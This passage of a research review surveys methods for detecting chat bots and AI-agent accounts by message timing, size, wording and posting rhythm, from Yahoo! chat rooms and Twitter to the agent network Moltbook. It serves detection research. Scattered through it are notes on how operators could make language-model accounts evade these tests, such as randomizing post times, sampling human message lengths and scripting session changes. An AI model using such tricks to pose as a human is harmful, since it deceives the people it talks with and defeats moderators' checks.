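*Humans and Bots in Internet Chat* (Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues, 2011), the journal version of the study, adds 64 hours of logs from October 2008 that feature a more elaborate responder bot. Its developer wrote over 11,000 rules by hand, compared with fewer than 100 for a basic responder bot, and gave it material on each room's topic, such as evolution for a room about religion.

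People found the advanced bot much more convincing than the periodic and basic responder bots. The researchers counted how often someone replied to a bot by name, leaving out replies that told it to shut up. Periodic bots got 0.24 replies per hundred messages, basic responder bots got 1.31, and the advanced bot got 9.57. Many of the replies to the advanced bot came from people who kept talking to it.

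The bot's better conversation barely helped it escape detection. The timing tests caught 0% and 4% of its samples, much as they had with basic responder bots, but the CCE test on message size still caught 91%. The operator had improved what the bot wrote but left the sequence of message lengths largely unchanged.

The researchers also wanted to test a bot that would be hard to detect by either message timing or message size. The logs contained no such bot, so they simulated one by giving the messages of replay bots the delays of responder bots. The size tests caught none of the samples, and the timing tests caught 3% and 13%. The entropy tests still flagged enough samples to train the content classifier, which uses the wording of messages. It caught 83% of the simulated bots from 25 messages and all of them from 100.

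That last result depends on the bot reusing phrases. An account run by a language model can reply when someone writes and vary its message lengths without ever repeating a sentence.

### Contest transcripts

McIntire, McIntire and Havig (2010), in *Methods for chatbot detection in distributed text-based communications*, also found evidence that message size and delay can separate people from chatbots. They were less concerned with spam than with bots that try to extract information, and they suggested questions that a user or moderator could ask a suspected bot.

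Researchers turned to transcripts of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges chatted by text with hidden partners, some of them programs, and tried to tell which were human. Mu, Shen and Kirby (2017) explain in *Support Vector Machine Classifier Based on Approximate Entropy Metric* that the transcripts leave no doubt about who was a machine. The programs were also built to hold a conversation, whereas most chat-room bots were built only to get someone to click a link.

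Mu and colleagues analysed 9,206 messages from 254 conversations in five contests between 1996 and 2008. They measured response latency, whereas the Yahoo! tests used the delays between messages. They gave a classifier each participant's average latency and average word count, then added entropy measures of both.

In the 2008 contest, where conversations averaged 19 messages, the two averages alone gave an accuracy of 85%, and adding entropy raised it only to 87%. In 2004, when conversations averaged 54 messages, the averages gave 92%, and adding approximate entropy, a measure of how often similar stretches of a sequence continue in similar ways, raised accuracy to 97%. Measures of order need long conversations to add much to simple averages.

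The averages did not always transfer from one contest to another. A classifier trained on the 2004 contest correctly labeled only 60% of the 2008 participants. Always answering "human" would have been right at least half the time, because one side of every conversation was a human judge. Adding entropy raised accuracy to 76%. Training on the 1996 contest happened to work well for 2008, at 87%. Average latency probably reflects a particular year's programs and chat software as much as it reflects machines in general.

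### Rate and repetition on Twitch

Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016), in *Information Overload in Group Communication*, studied how people behave in crowded chats on Twitch, a video streaming site, using about 1.3 billion messages from 2014. To remove bots, which would have distorted the results, they tried two features. One was the average time between an account's messages, ignoring breaks of more than an hour. The other was the compression ratio, the size of all the account's messages after compression divided by their size before. This ratio roughly measures the entropy of the account's wording. Repetitive text compresses well, so a low ratio suggests a bot.

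They read the messages of 256 accounts and identified 49 bots, 92 ordinary users and 59 "copy-pasters", which posted only quick bursts of the same pasted text. To their surprise, the average time between messages separated the groups poorly, probably because an average discards the regularity that exposed the Yahoo! bots. A bot that posts exactly every three minutes has the same average as a viewer who posts at irregular intervals that average three minutes.

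The compression ratio worked well. No bot in the sample scored above 0.44, so the researchers removed all 43,026 accounts below that threshold. They wanted to miss as few bots as possible and accepted that they would remove some people too. That tradeoff makes sense for cleaning a dataset but not for banning users. Many of these bots had no reason to hide, since they posted scores, greeted viewers or advertised for the channel's owner.

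### How long language models take to reply

The bots in these studies had their answers ready, so any delay was the operator's choice. A language model takes time to generate its answer. Several sources from 2025 and 2026 measure this delay, but none covers accounts that pose as people.

*Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) found that generation time grows almost linearly with the number of tokens generated. Many newer models also generate long reasoning before the visible answer, so the answer's length can be a poor guide to the wait. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), GPT-5 took 1 to 2 seconds to produce the first token of its answer when set to reason as little as possible, and 22 to 53 seconds when set to reason hard.

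*Worth the Wait?* gives complete reply times from WildChat, a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, and compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare the answers of two models. Some compar:IA answers came from a store of earlier replies instead of being newly generated.

| What was timed | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stored replies, compar:IA | median 0.3 s | *Worth the Wait?* |
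| First token, GPT-4.1-nano | 0.3–0.5 s | *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* |
| First token, GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 22–53 s | *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* |
| Whole reply, WildChat | median 6 s, middle half 2–13 s | *Worth the Wait?* |
| Whole reply, compar:IA | median 20 s, middle half 9–39 s | *Worth the Wait?* |
| Whole reply, ChatGPT | mean 18.4 s | *ShareChat* |
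| Whole reply, Grok | mean 24.6 s | *ShareChat* |

These times overlap heavily with human ones. *Don't Wait to Reply* assumes that people type 30 to 60 words a minute. At that speed, a 20-word message takes 20 to 40 seconds, which is an ordinary wait for a model that reasons first. People who judge by speed also mistake humans for bots. *Worth the Wait?* cites a customer service field experiment in which customers who had just seen a chatbot fail took unusually quick replies from human agents as a sign that they were still talking to the bot.

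A model's natural latency is also irregular. On compar:IA, reply times still varied by a factor of about two either way after allowing for the model, the month and the length of the answer and its reasoning. If reply times follow a log-normal distribution, this spread corresponds to a CoV of roughly 0.7, not far below the value of 1 for independent random events. A fault in the site's server, which let one slow model hold up other requests, probably added to the variation.

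Very long delays distinguish the two sides more clearly. Of 5.2 million chatbot replies in WildChat, only 26 took more than ten minutes. In *ShareChat*, which has send times for conversations that people chose to make public, the human side took 931 seconds on average to answer Grok and longer to answer ChatGPT, even with the longest 1% of times excluded. However, an operator can easily add long pauses.

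*ShareChat* also shows why a model's timing patterns are an unreliable way to identify it. As conversations went on, ChatGPT tended to answer faster and Grok more slowly, while users' times hardly changed. The ChatGPT logs span four model upgrades, which may explain some of its trend. A detector trained on either trend would be fitted to one company's servers in one period.

### Old tests against language-model accounts

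An entropy test on message delays should still detect a language model that sends messages on a timer, because the test doesn't use the text of the messages. But most accounts that hold conversations reply when someone writes to them, and for these an analyst needs response latency. Response latency is harder to compute in a crowded room than in a private chat, because the analyst has to work out which message a bot is answering.

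None of these studies tried the size tests on a language model. Without instructions about length, a model can be detected by its long messages. In *ShareChat*, the chatbots' messages averaged 1,115 tokens and the users' 135. An operator can ask for shorter messages, and could also draw a target length for each one from human logs. The simulated bots of 2011 had human lengths of this kind, and the size tests missed all of them. Operators may not take this step, and the developer who wrote 11,000 rules did not.

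Measures of repeated wording have lost the most usefulness. The content classifier and the compression ratio both worked because bots repeated themselves. Bots that use language models don't have to, although a campaign may still repeat a link or a sales pitch across accounts.

Setting cutoffs from human behaviour alone has held up better, since it let the entropy tests keep working when the bots changed and the content classifier failed. The method does need a sample with no bots in it. In 2007 a reader could produce one in about 100 hours, but a reader today cannot reliably tell which accounts to leave out.

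## Account timestamps: posting rhythm over days and weeks

The Yahoo! researchers needed the logs of whole chat rooms. On Twitter, now X, anyone could for years download a public account's posts, timestamped to the second and often going back months. These posts rarely reveal response latency because the partner's messages are missing. But they show patterns that an hour of chat can't, such as whether posts cluster on particular seconds or minutes, how activity rises and falls over a day or a week, and how long the account keeps posting before it goes quiet.

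### Seconds and minutes

People have no reason to prefer one minute or second over another when they post, so the minutes and seconds of several hundred posts by one person should spread almost evenly, however uneven that person's day is. Programs often post when a job scheduler (software that runs tasks at set times) starts them, so their posts may cluster just after the hour or at the start of a minute. In 2011, Zhang and Paxson built a test for automated Twitter accounts based on this difference.

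The test uses Pearson's chi-square statistic, which *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets* (2018) gives as

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

The analyst divides the hour into bins and counts the posts in each. Oᵢ is the count in bin *i*, and Eᵢ is the count an even spread would produce. A second test does the same for the seconds within a minute.

Suppose an account has sent 120 posts and the analyst uses twelve five-minute bins, so that Eᵢ is 10. If 32 posts fall in the first five minutes of the hour and 8 in each of the other bins, χ² is 22²/10 + 11 × 2²/10 = 52.8. If posts were equally likely to fall in any bin, χ² would exceed 31.3 only about once in a thousand times, so chance is a poor explanation.

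*On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets* warns that the result depends on the choice of bins. A bot that posts exactly every 25 minutes, starting on the hour, posts at :00, :25, :50, :15 and so on. After five hours it has used each of the twelve five-minute marks once, so with five-minute bins χ² is 0 and the posts look evenly spread. With one-minute bins, the bot fills only 12 of 60 and fails the test. The seconds in its timestamps also reveal the automation, because they never change. Narrow bins need more data, though. The usual rule of thumb is at least five expected posts per bin, so sixty bins require 300 posts.

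Zhang and Paxson found a high degree of automation in 16% of active Twitter accounts. At the time, Twitter showed which program had sent each post. Of the accounts that appeared to post only through a web browser, 11% were automated and had faked the program name.

The test detects scheduled posting, whether a person or a machine wrote the posts. It will flag a press officer who writes ten posts on Monday morning and schedules them to go out on the hour, and it will miss a bot that adds a random number of minutes and seconds to each delay.

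Detecting bots by their posting rhythm also requires a long record. *Broker Bots* (2014), a study of automated accounts during major news events, found patterns like Zhang and Paxson's when it plotted a week of each account's posts. When it used only the posts about an event, which might last hours or a few days, very active people and bots looked alike.

### Humans, bots and cyborgs

Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts*, applied the entropy measures from the Yahoo! study to Twitter. They collected 512,407 accounts in autumn 2009, mostly by starting from five random users and working outwards through follower lists. They then classified accounts by reading them, usually 60 or more tweets from each, until they had 2,000 humans, 2,000 bots and 2,000 "cyborgs", or hybrid accounts. In a typical cyborg account, the owner chatted occasionally while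 a program posted headlines from a news feed.

Their classifier was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Its inputs included the entropy of the delays between tweets, the presence of spam wording, the share of tweets with links and the programs used to send the tweets. The researchers calculated entropy only for accounts with more than 100 tweets.

With all its inputs, the classifier was 96.0% accurate. It almost never confused people with bots. Most of its errors involved cyborgs, 3.3% of which it classified as human and 5.1% as bots. Entropy was the best single input, with 82.8% accuracy on its own, compared with 33% for guessing among three equal groups. Of the other inputs the paper discusses, the share of tweets with links was the most accurate, at 74.9%.

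The entropy result also depends least on the labels. When the researchers sorted accounts by hand, they looked at links, spam and the sending program, then gave the classifier the same information, so its success with those inputs partly shows that it had learned their sorting rules. They did not calculate the intervals between posts while labelling, although they treated "excessive automation" as a sign of a bot and might have noticed an account that posted every hour.

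The researchers then ran the classifier on all the accounts they had collected and estimated that 10.5% were bots. Their original 2010 paper, *Who is Tweeting on Twitter*, had used a simpler classifier on the same accounts and estimated 13.8%. Changing the method removed about 17,000 bots from the count. The later classifier also mislabels some cyborgs as bots. If 36% of users were cyborgs, the share it gave, these errors would amount to about 1.8% of all users, which is more than a sixth of the bots it reported.

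Chu and colleagues expected timing to be hard for operators to fake, since a bot could copy human rhythms only by tweeting much less. They thought the program used to send tweets was even more reliable evidence, because posting through the website required a person to log in. The accounts with false browser labels that Zhang and Paxson found had already weakened that argument, and it fails for an AI agent that operates a real browser.

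Some bots avoid the entropy test by barely posting. Over their lifetimes, the bots in this study sent fewer tweets than the people did, because they posted intensively for a while and then stayed silent for long periods. *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet* (Echeverria, Besel and Zhou, 2017) describes an extreme case, in which most accounts tweeted only in their first two minutes. Such accounts have no daily rhythm to analyse, though their abrupt silence is itself a pattern.

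### Whether bots are more regular than people

Tavares and Faisal (2013), in *Scaling-Laws of Human Broadcast Communication*, seem to have found that bots post less regularly than people, contrary to what tests based on entropy or on fixed minutes assume. They compared personal accounts, "managed" accounts run by staff at large companies, and bots taken from online lists. They started with 100 of each and dropped accounts that gave no time zone, which left 86 personal accounts, 91 managed ones and 67 bots, with about 165,000 tweets. Bots were much more likely to lack a time zone, so this step may have removed some of the crudest bots.

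The researchers used only two facts about each tweet: the local time and the delay since the previous one. For each type of account, they worked out how common every time and delay was. To classify an account left out of this calculation, they added up the log probabilities of its tweets under each type and chose the type with the highest total.

| Information used | Personal or managed | Personal, managed or bot |
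|---|---|---|
| Delay between tweets | 71.5% | 54.2% |
| Time of day | 78.5% | 70.6% |
| Both | 83.1% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% |

The 83% accuracy therefore applies to separating two kinds of account that people run. Adding bots lowered it to 73%. When the researchers trained on 70% of the accounts and tested on the rest, accuracy was 84.6% without bots and 75.8% with them.

The account types differed mostly in the time of day they posted. Personal accounts were busiest at 9 pm, while managed accounts followed office hours, with a dip at lunch. Bots posted either at a steady rate around the clock or mostly in one or a few particular hours. Delays between tweets had a heavy tail for both bots and people, so a heavy tail does not show that an account is human.

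In a second experiment, researchers at Imperial College London predicted the delay before an account's next tweet from the delays of other accounts of the same type. The average R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.66 for personal accounts, 0.72 for managed ones and 0.52 for bots. Based on this result, the university announced that automated accounts were "more random than humans" in their timing.

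These scores compare an account with others of its type, whereas entropy compares it with its own past, so bots can be less uniform than people as a group even if many individual bots are more regular. For example, if half of all bots posted every ten minutes and the other half once a day, each bot would be perfectly regular, but their pooled delays would not predict any single bot's timing well. The bots' scores also varied about three times as much as the personal accounts' scores, which suggests a mixture of very different programs.

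Tavares and Faisal suggest another reason, that some bots react to outside events such as news. Each of those bots would also be irregular on its own, like the responder bots in the Yahoo! rooms. A detector should therefore look for an account that fits no human pattern rather than one that fits a typical bot, because there may be no typical bot.

Human patterns also differ between samples. The human accounts Chu and colleagues studied were most active on weekdays, mostly during office hours. The personal accounts Tavares and Faisal studied posted evenly through the week and peaked in the evening. A cutoff based on one of these groups could wrongly flag people from the other.

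### Copying the human day

Chu and colleagues noted that some bots had a setting that limited tweets to certain hours, so an operator can easily add a nightly gap that looks like sleep. The lack of a gap is also weak evidence of automation, since a team working in shifts may post around the clock. However, imitating human timing on one scale does not make the timing on other scales look human.

In *Five Incidents, One Theme* (2013), Verkamp and Gupta studied spam that flooded political hashtags in China, Syria, Russia and Mexico in 2011 and 2012 to drown out protest. They found scheduled spam whose volume followed the daily cycle of human activity but still spiked at fixed minutes. Counting posts by minute of the hour would have exposed the scheduler, even though the hourly totals would have looked human.

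Verkamp and Gupta found the spam hard to generalize about because it varied so much between the five incidents, so the posting rhythm of one campaign would have been a poor guide to the next. In every case, though, the operators had registered the accounts in blocks under automatically generated usernames.

### Changes within a session

People's behavior also changes as they keep posting. Pozzana and Ferrara (2018), in *Measuring bot and human behavioral dynamics*, used tweets from the two weeks before the second round of France's 2017 presidential election. They split each account's tweets into sessions, starting a new one after any break of at least 60 minutes, and compared 13,000 human sessions with 1,500 bot sessions of 20 to 25 tweets.

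Over the first 20 tweets of a session, people retweeted and replied more and mentioned more users, while the text they wrote got shorter. The researchers attribute this to growing engagement with others and to declining effort. Bots showed no such trends. A bot that draws each message's length independently from a set of human message lengths would match the human average but lack the gradual shortening. These trends are averages over thousands of sessions, so one session of 20 tweets may be too noisy to show them.

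Pozzana and Ferrara also trained classifiers on a separate dataset of 8.4 million tweets from humans and 3.4 million from spam bots. In cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of its training, the average AUC was between 81% and 86%. They report an AUC of 97% for the best models, but that test included the tweets those models had trained on.

On the same test, removing the session information lowered the AUC of three models by 14 points, to 83%, but a fourth model's by only 4. The session information was the tweet's position in the session, the session's length and an identification number. If tweets from one session appeared in both the training and the test data, a model could have memorized which numbers belonged to bots. The gain from session information may therefore overstate how much the behaviour itself helps.

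The delays between tweets had heavy tails for both bots and humans. Both groups also showed peaks at multiples of five minutes, though the bots' peaks were much sharper. The human peaks could come partly from people who use scheduling tools and partly from bots that the researchers had labelled as human.

### How researchers decide which accounts are bots

Every accuracy figure above depends on how the accounts were labelled. Like the Yahoo! researchers, Chu and colleagues left out accounts they found hard to classify, which makes their classifier look more accurate. Tavares and Faisal's online lists presumably over-represented bots whose makers were open about them. Pozzana and Ferrara's trends depend on Botometer, a program that scored Twitter accounts from 0 (human) to 1 (bot) using more than a thousand features.

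Pozzana and Ferrara labelled the 5% of accounts with the highest Botometer scores (about 19,000) as bots. This rule labels the same number of accounts as bots whether the real share is 1% or 20%. They point out that Botometer used no information about sessions, so their main finding does not just reflect how it scores accounts. But timing was one of its six groups of features, so it may have scored some accounts highly partly because they posted regularly. The sharper five-minute peaks among bots are therefore weaker evidence than the changes within sessions.

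In 2020, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer by collecting its scores over three months for 4,134 accounts, in English and German, that they already knew to be human or automated. The scores were imprecise, especially in German, and shifted enough over time that even cautious cutoffs misclassified both people and bots. In 2022, Gallwitz and Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots, meaning automated accounts that pose as people to sway opinion. They found none, and most of the accounts clearly belonged to ordinary people.

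Hays and colleagues (2023) examined the benchmark sets of labelled accounts that researchers use to train and compare bot detectors. On most sets, simple decision trees with only a few yes-or-no questions did nearly as well as the best detectors. Detectors trained on some sets also did poorly on others. Both findings suggest that the detectors had learned how each set was collected, usually from one source and with one kind of bot, rather than what bots have in common.

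Botometer's developers answered that researchers should compare the scores of whole groups and check individual accounts by hand, rather than sort accounts with a single fixed cutoff. They also rebuilt the program with separate classifiers for different kinds of bot. Pozzana and Ferrara cite an earlier analysis by the developers, in which results about how bots and people interact barely changed for cutoffs between 0.4 and 0.6. This addresses the concern that a study's results depend on its cutoff, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

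The replies are reasonable advice for careful users, but they don't make studies that counted bots with one cutoff reliable. Gallwitz and Kreil's finding doesn't show that Twitter has no bots. Zhang and Paxson's test found plenty of automation, though much of it, such as news feeds, isn't a social bot in this sense. A University of Cambridge article, *Celebrity Twitter accounts display bot like behaviour*, notes that CNN and the BBC rely on automation to share their stories. Studies that look for automation, deception or spam may label the same account differently and all be correct.

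Black-market sales of retweets can provide better ground truth. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021) studied accounts identified through these sales. They differed clearly from people in the share of their posts that were retweets and in the time between successive retweets of the same post, which is a sign of coordination. Other measures, including how much the accounts posted and how long each waited between retweets, contradicted common assumptions about bots. Labels from sales avoid the circularity of testing one detector against another's labels, but they cover only operators who sell to the public.

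### Closed data and language-model accounts

Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. Botometer had to fetch an account's data from Twitter to score it, so afterwards it offered only scores based on older data. Outside researchers also lost the cheapest way to check one another's labels. Accounts had always disappeared (Pozzana and Ferrara could not score 27,000 users whose accounts were gone by the time they looked), but until then researchers could replace old samples with new ones. Many now test on archives, whose bots predate current language models.

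Research from 2025 and 2026 on language-model accounts has mostly studied evidence other than posting rhythm. Trokhymovych and colleagues judged the wording of bots from 2023, and Eckhaus and colleagues timed an agent within single games. Neither experiment followed an account's posting times over weeks, so the effect of language models on posting rhythm has to be inferred from how the accounts work.

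Zhang and Paxson's test, like the entropy tests, ignores wording, so it should still detect a language-model account that posts on a schedule, unless the operator randomizes the minutes and seconds. That takes only a line or two of code. Imitating how people's posting changes during a session takes more work, but an operator could instruct the model to write shorter posts and reply more often as the session continues. An AI agent is a harder case because its rhythm depends on both the model's choices and the software that triggers it.

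## A natural experiment on Moltbook, a network for AI agents

Moltbook is a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents may post, though people can read it. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

Many of these agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. OpenClaw's scheduler, called the heartbeat, wakes the agent at set intervals to work through a checklist, read the feed and decide whether to post or comment. The agent then goes dormant until the next heartbeat. In the site's first days, Moltbook instructed agents to check in at intervals of four hours or more. An agent can also respond immediately when another agent mentions it by name.

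Bot detection usually means identifying which accounts are machines. On Moltbook every account is supposed to be one, so researchers instead try to identify which accounts a person is steering. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that an agent's owner writes the files that set its beliefs, tone and posting rules, so no agent there is fully independent. The owner can also tell the agent to post something immediately. Journalists at 404 Media found a security hole that let anyone post as any agent, so a person could also bypass the agent. Timing might reveal a sudden prompt or a human typist, but it can't reveal who wrote an agent's opinions, because the agent wakes on the same schedule whoever wrote them.

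### Sorting agents by posting rhythm

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments that 55,932 agents wrote over fourteen days, then calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV, the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the intervals between each agent's posts. Li reasoned that an agent on a heartbeat schedule posts at regular intervals, and that human prompting makes the intervals irregular. Li excluded comments because agents can reply to a mention at any time, so their comments would look irregular even without human prompting.

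Only 9,838 authors (17.6%) had the five posts Li required. Of these, 15.3% had a CoV below 0.5, which Li read as autonomous, and 54.8% had a CoV above 1.0, which Li read as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% were ambiguous. Five posts give only four intervals, too few for a stable estimate of CoV. By Kim and Jo's formula, an author who posted five times at random moments would typically have a CoV of about 0.77 and fall in the ambiguous group.

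Li used this method to argue that people were behind the themes that made Moltbook famous, such as agents claiming to be conscious, founding a religion about crustaceans and denouncing humanity. Li traced six themes and could calculate a CoV for the originators of four. None of the four had a CoV below 0.5, but if timing had nothing to do with who starts a theme, there would still be a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that all four fell outside the regular 15.3%. Stronger evidence for Li's conclusion comes from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, who traced several of the most viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site.

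### The shutdown as a test

Li didn't know which agents people were steering, so Li tested the method indirectly, first by comparing the timing groups with two other possible signs of human involvement. These were promotional or task-like wording, and features of the X account that owned the agent, such as having no followers. Timing had almost no association with either sign. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both. Li concludes that the three signals capture separate kinds of human influence. It's just as possible that timing doesn't measure human influence, or that the other two signs are poor ones. For example, an owner without followers may be new to X.

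Researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read Moltbook's database, which held about 1.5 million agent keys belonging to some 17,000 human accounts. The site went offline, and when it returned on 3 February it had cancelled every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li treats the shutdown as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects two groups differently, much as a researcher's intervention would.

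Such a test needs a clear prediction about which group will return first, but Li gives two contradictory explanations. In the introduction, irregular agents return first because the owners of regular ones had to notice the outage before logging in again. In the results, heartbeat agents resume first because they needed no new login. The version of 12 February 2026, which extends the data from ten days to fourteen, still contains both explanations. The first is more plausible because the reset applied to every agent, and one figure supports it. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of authors overall.

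Even this comparison is weak. The 36.9% matches Li's earlier ten-day analysis, which included authors with as few as three posts. The share is 54.8% in the fourteen-day analysis, so the gap may be much smaller.

The shutdown itself also made timing irregular. Suppose an agent posts at every four-hour check and misses eleven checks during a 44-hour outage. If its record contains 60 gaps of 4 hours and one of 48, its CoV is 1.18, and Li's method would classify it as human-influenced even though it posts on a fixed schedule. Li mentions removing intervals shorter than a second but not the gap left by the outage. Every account that posted both before and after the shutdown has this gap, while accounts that joined later don't. The first accounts to return would therefore tend to look irregular whether or not anyone was steering them.

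The length of the outage is uncertain too. Li gives it as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the methods section are 68 hours apart. The introduction gives the start date as 1 February, which would fit 44 hours. With either start date, there should have been no comments on 2 February, yet Li's data include 101 from four accounts that day. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February in the 40 days of data they collected from the site for *Form Without Function*. Li warns that errors may remain because the work went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools.

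### Irregular timing at machine speed

Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured the CoV of Moltbook agents, but they read irregular timing as a sign of automation. Of the 100 most active agents that were still active when data collection ended on 9 March, 99 had irregular timing.

These agents acted too fast to be people typing. Their median intervals between actions were below four minutes, and 26.1% of all intervals were shorter than a second. The busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. The agents worked in bursts separated by idle periods, a pattern Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to programs that process tasks in batches.

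| | Li | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 14 days from late January | 40 days to 9 March |
| Accounts | 9,838 with at least five posts | 100 most active that were still active |
| Events counted | Posts | Posts and comments |
| CoV counted as irregular | Above 1.0 | 0.7 or above |
| Share irregular | 54.8% | 99% |
| Interpretation | A person is steering the agent | A program is working in bursts |

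The different cutoffs explain only part of the gap. With a cutoff of 0.7, Li would have counted some of the ambiguous group as irregular, but the total could not have passed 84.7%.

Counting comments as well as posts can greatly change the result. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes and makes one post and four comments within a few seconds. Four of every five intervals are then close to zero, and the fifth lasts almost 30 minutes. For *k* actions per waking, the CoV is about √(*k* − 1), which is 2 for five actions. If the analyst counts only posts, the same agent has a CoV of 0.

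The 100 agents were the most active accounts, averaging about 5,460 intervals each. An agent that acted once at every half-hour check would act only 1,920 times in 40 days. The sample therefore selects agents that act in bursts or ignore the heartbeat, and leaves out the less active, regular ones that Li's method was designed to find.

Speed shows that software sent the messages, but not that it acted alone, because somebody may have written a script to flood the site. The 99 agents show that irregular timing isn't evidence of a person at the keyboard. Lewis (2026) goes further in *Autoreflection*, concluding that machine signatures in the records of three Moltbook agents rule out a person working them like puppets.

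### Four accounts with a third of the comments

Li's most convincing finding of automation was the output of four accounts, and it did not depend on CoV. These accounts, 0.02% of the total, wrote 32.4% of the comments that Li had collected up to 5 February (131,399 of 405,707). Almost all of their comments with usable timestamps (118,199 of 118,455) came on 5 February, roughly one every three seconds from each account, all day.

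In 877 cases, at least two of the four accounts commented on the same post. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and 76% of the gaps were under a minute. The accounts also chose similar posts, nearly all with fewer than ten upvotes, and commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters. Li infers that one person ran all four accounts with a script that worked through posts in order. After the platform intervened, the four accounts' share of activity fell from 32.1% to 0.5%.

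The rate of commenting leaves little doubt that the accounts were automated. The evidence for a single operator is good but less certain. Four unrelated scripts reading the same feed of new posts could also comment within seconds of one another, though that would not as easily explain why all four became active on the same day.

The 32.4% is the four accounts' share of the comments Li collected. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded 2.2 million comments on the busiest day between 4 and 6 February, nearly five times as many as Li collected in fourteen days. Li may have missed many comments, both by the four accounts and by others, so the four accounts' share of all comments posted could be higher or lower.

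These accounts also show a problem with sorting agents into autonomous and human-influenced. If Li is right about them, a person decided what the software should do, and the software then wrote at a speed no person could match.

### Agents that rarely answer each other

Li also measured reciprocity, the share of links between accounts that run both ways. A link runs from one agent to another when the first has commented on the second's post. Of 68,207 links, 1.09% ran both ways, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3% over a longer period. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) also found less reciprocity on Moltbook than on Reddit.

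The agents were quick to comment but rarely held a conversation. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) found that most comments in the first week never received a direct reply, though any replies usually arrived within seconds. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, half of all first comments on a post arrived within 55 seconds, but 91.4% of post authors never commented in their own threads.

The site's instructions may explain much of this. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the checklist didn't tell agents to look for replies to their own posts until about 1 March, when Moltbook rewrote it and made such replies the top priority. The share of threads in which the post's author took part barely changed, from 13.1% to 12.7%, but the researchers had only four days of data after the rewrite.

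Low reciprocity is therefore a poor general sign of a machine. Agents that read a feed and comment on whatever is there show it, but reply-triggered bots have high reciprocity, and Clara answers every message Tom sends. Many human-run accounts, such as those of newspapers, also post without answering anyone.

### What a CoV threshold identifies

Li's threshold misses many agents that do follow the heartbeat, even when the analyst counts only posts. The heartbeat sets when an agent wakes, but the agent then decides whether to post. If it posts at random in a share *p* of its checks, the CoV of the intervals between its posts is

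√(1 − *p*)

An agent that posts at half its checks has a CoV of 0.71, and one that posts at a quarter of them has a CoV of 0.87. To score below 0.5, an agent has to post at more than three-quarters of its checks. An agent that is selective about when it posts, arguably the more autonomous kind, therefore falls into the ambiguous group.

Moltbook also changed the schedule during Li's study. Zerhoudi and colleagues found from archived copies of the site's instructions that the interval between checks fell from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. If we ignore the shutdown, an agent that posted at every check for seven days on the old schedule and four days on the new one would have a CoV of 1.19. Li's method would classify it as human-influenced even though it had followed its instructions exactly.

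Some owners set their own schedules. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes Moltbook agents that its researchers set to wake every 20 minutes. When server problems or the site's rate limits interrupted a session, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a faster or slower pace. Such restarts can disturb the rhythm of posts even when nobody tells the agent what to write.

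Eziz looked for the four-hour heartbeat in the activity of the whole site during its first week. The test measures how strongly events cluster at one point in a four-hour cycle, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for perfect agreement. The result was 0.03, and a search for repeating cycles found no dominant four-hour cycle. Individual accounts could still follow a heartbeat, because the patterns of agents that wake every four hours but started at different times would cancel out in the total. The site's total activity therefore cannot confirm the schedule on which Li's method depends.

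Changes to the instructions might be a better test of whether a person or an agent controls an account. Posts per day fell by 48% when the rewritten checklist included an instruction not to post merely because some time had passed. A person typing through an agent's account would have no reason to follow that instruction, so an agent is probably running any account whose habits change with the checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the effect across the whole site, but an analyst could look for it in each account with a long enough record.

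A CoV below 0.5 on Moltbook identifies accounts that post at nearly every beat of a steady schedule. This is good evidence of a scheduler, but a person may still choose the words, and Li accepts that an operator could imitate the heartbeat by scheduling prompts at regular intervals. A CoV above 1.0 does little to identify an account, because it is expected both from people and from software that works in bursts, changes schedule or replies to messages. Most machine-run accounts on other platforms have no shared heartbeat, so a threshold tuned to Moltbook's schedule would not transfer to them.

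## Dialogue datasets: whether each speaker influences the other

People adapt to each other as they talk, which linguists call accommodation. If one writes short, cheerful messages, the other tends to start doing the same, usually without noticing. A language model adapts too, because it generates each reply from everything its partner has written, but its partner may not adapt to it in return. If so, influence would be mutual between two people but mostly one-way between a person and a machine.

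Unlike the regular posting on Moltbook, this signal doesn't depend on a schedule. Tom could look for it himself, because he sees both sides of his chat with Clara. An operator might find it hard to fake, since half of the evidence is the other person's behavior.

### The Granger test

*ChatbotID* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a detector on this idea. It converts each speaker's messages into series of numbers, such as message lengths, sentiment scores (how positive the tone is) and topic scores. A chat with twelve messages from each side gives two series of twelve sentiment scores.

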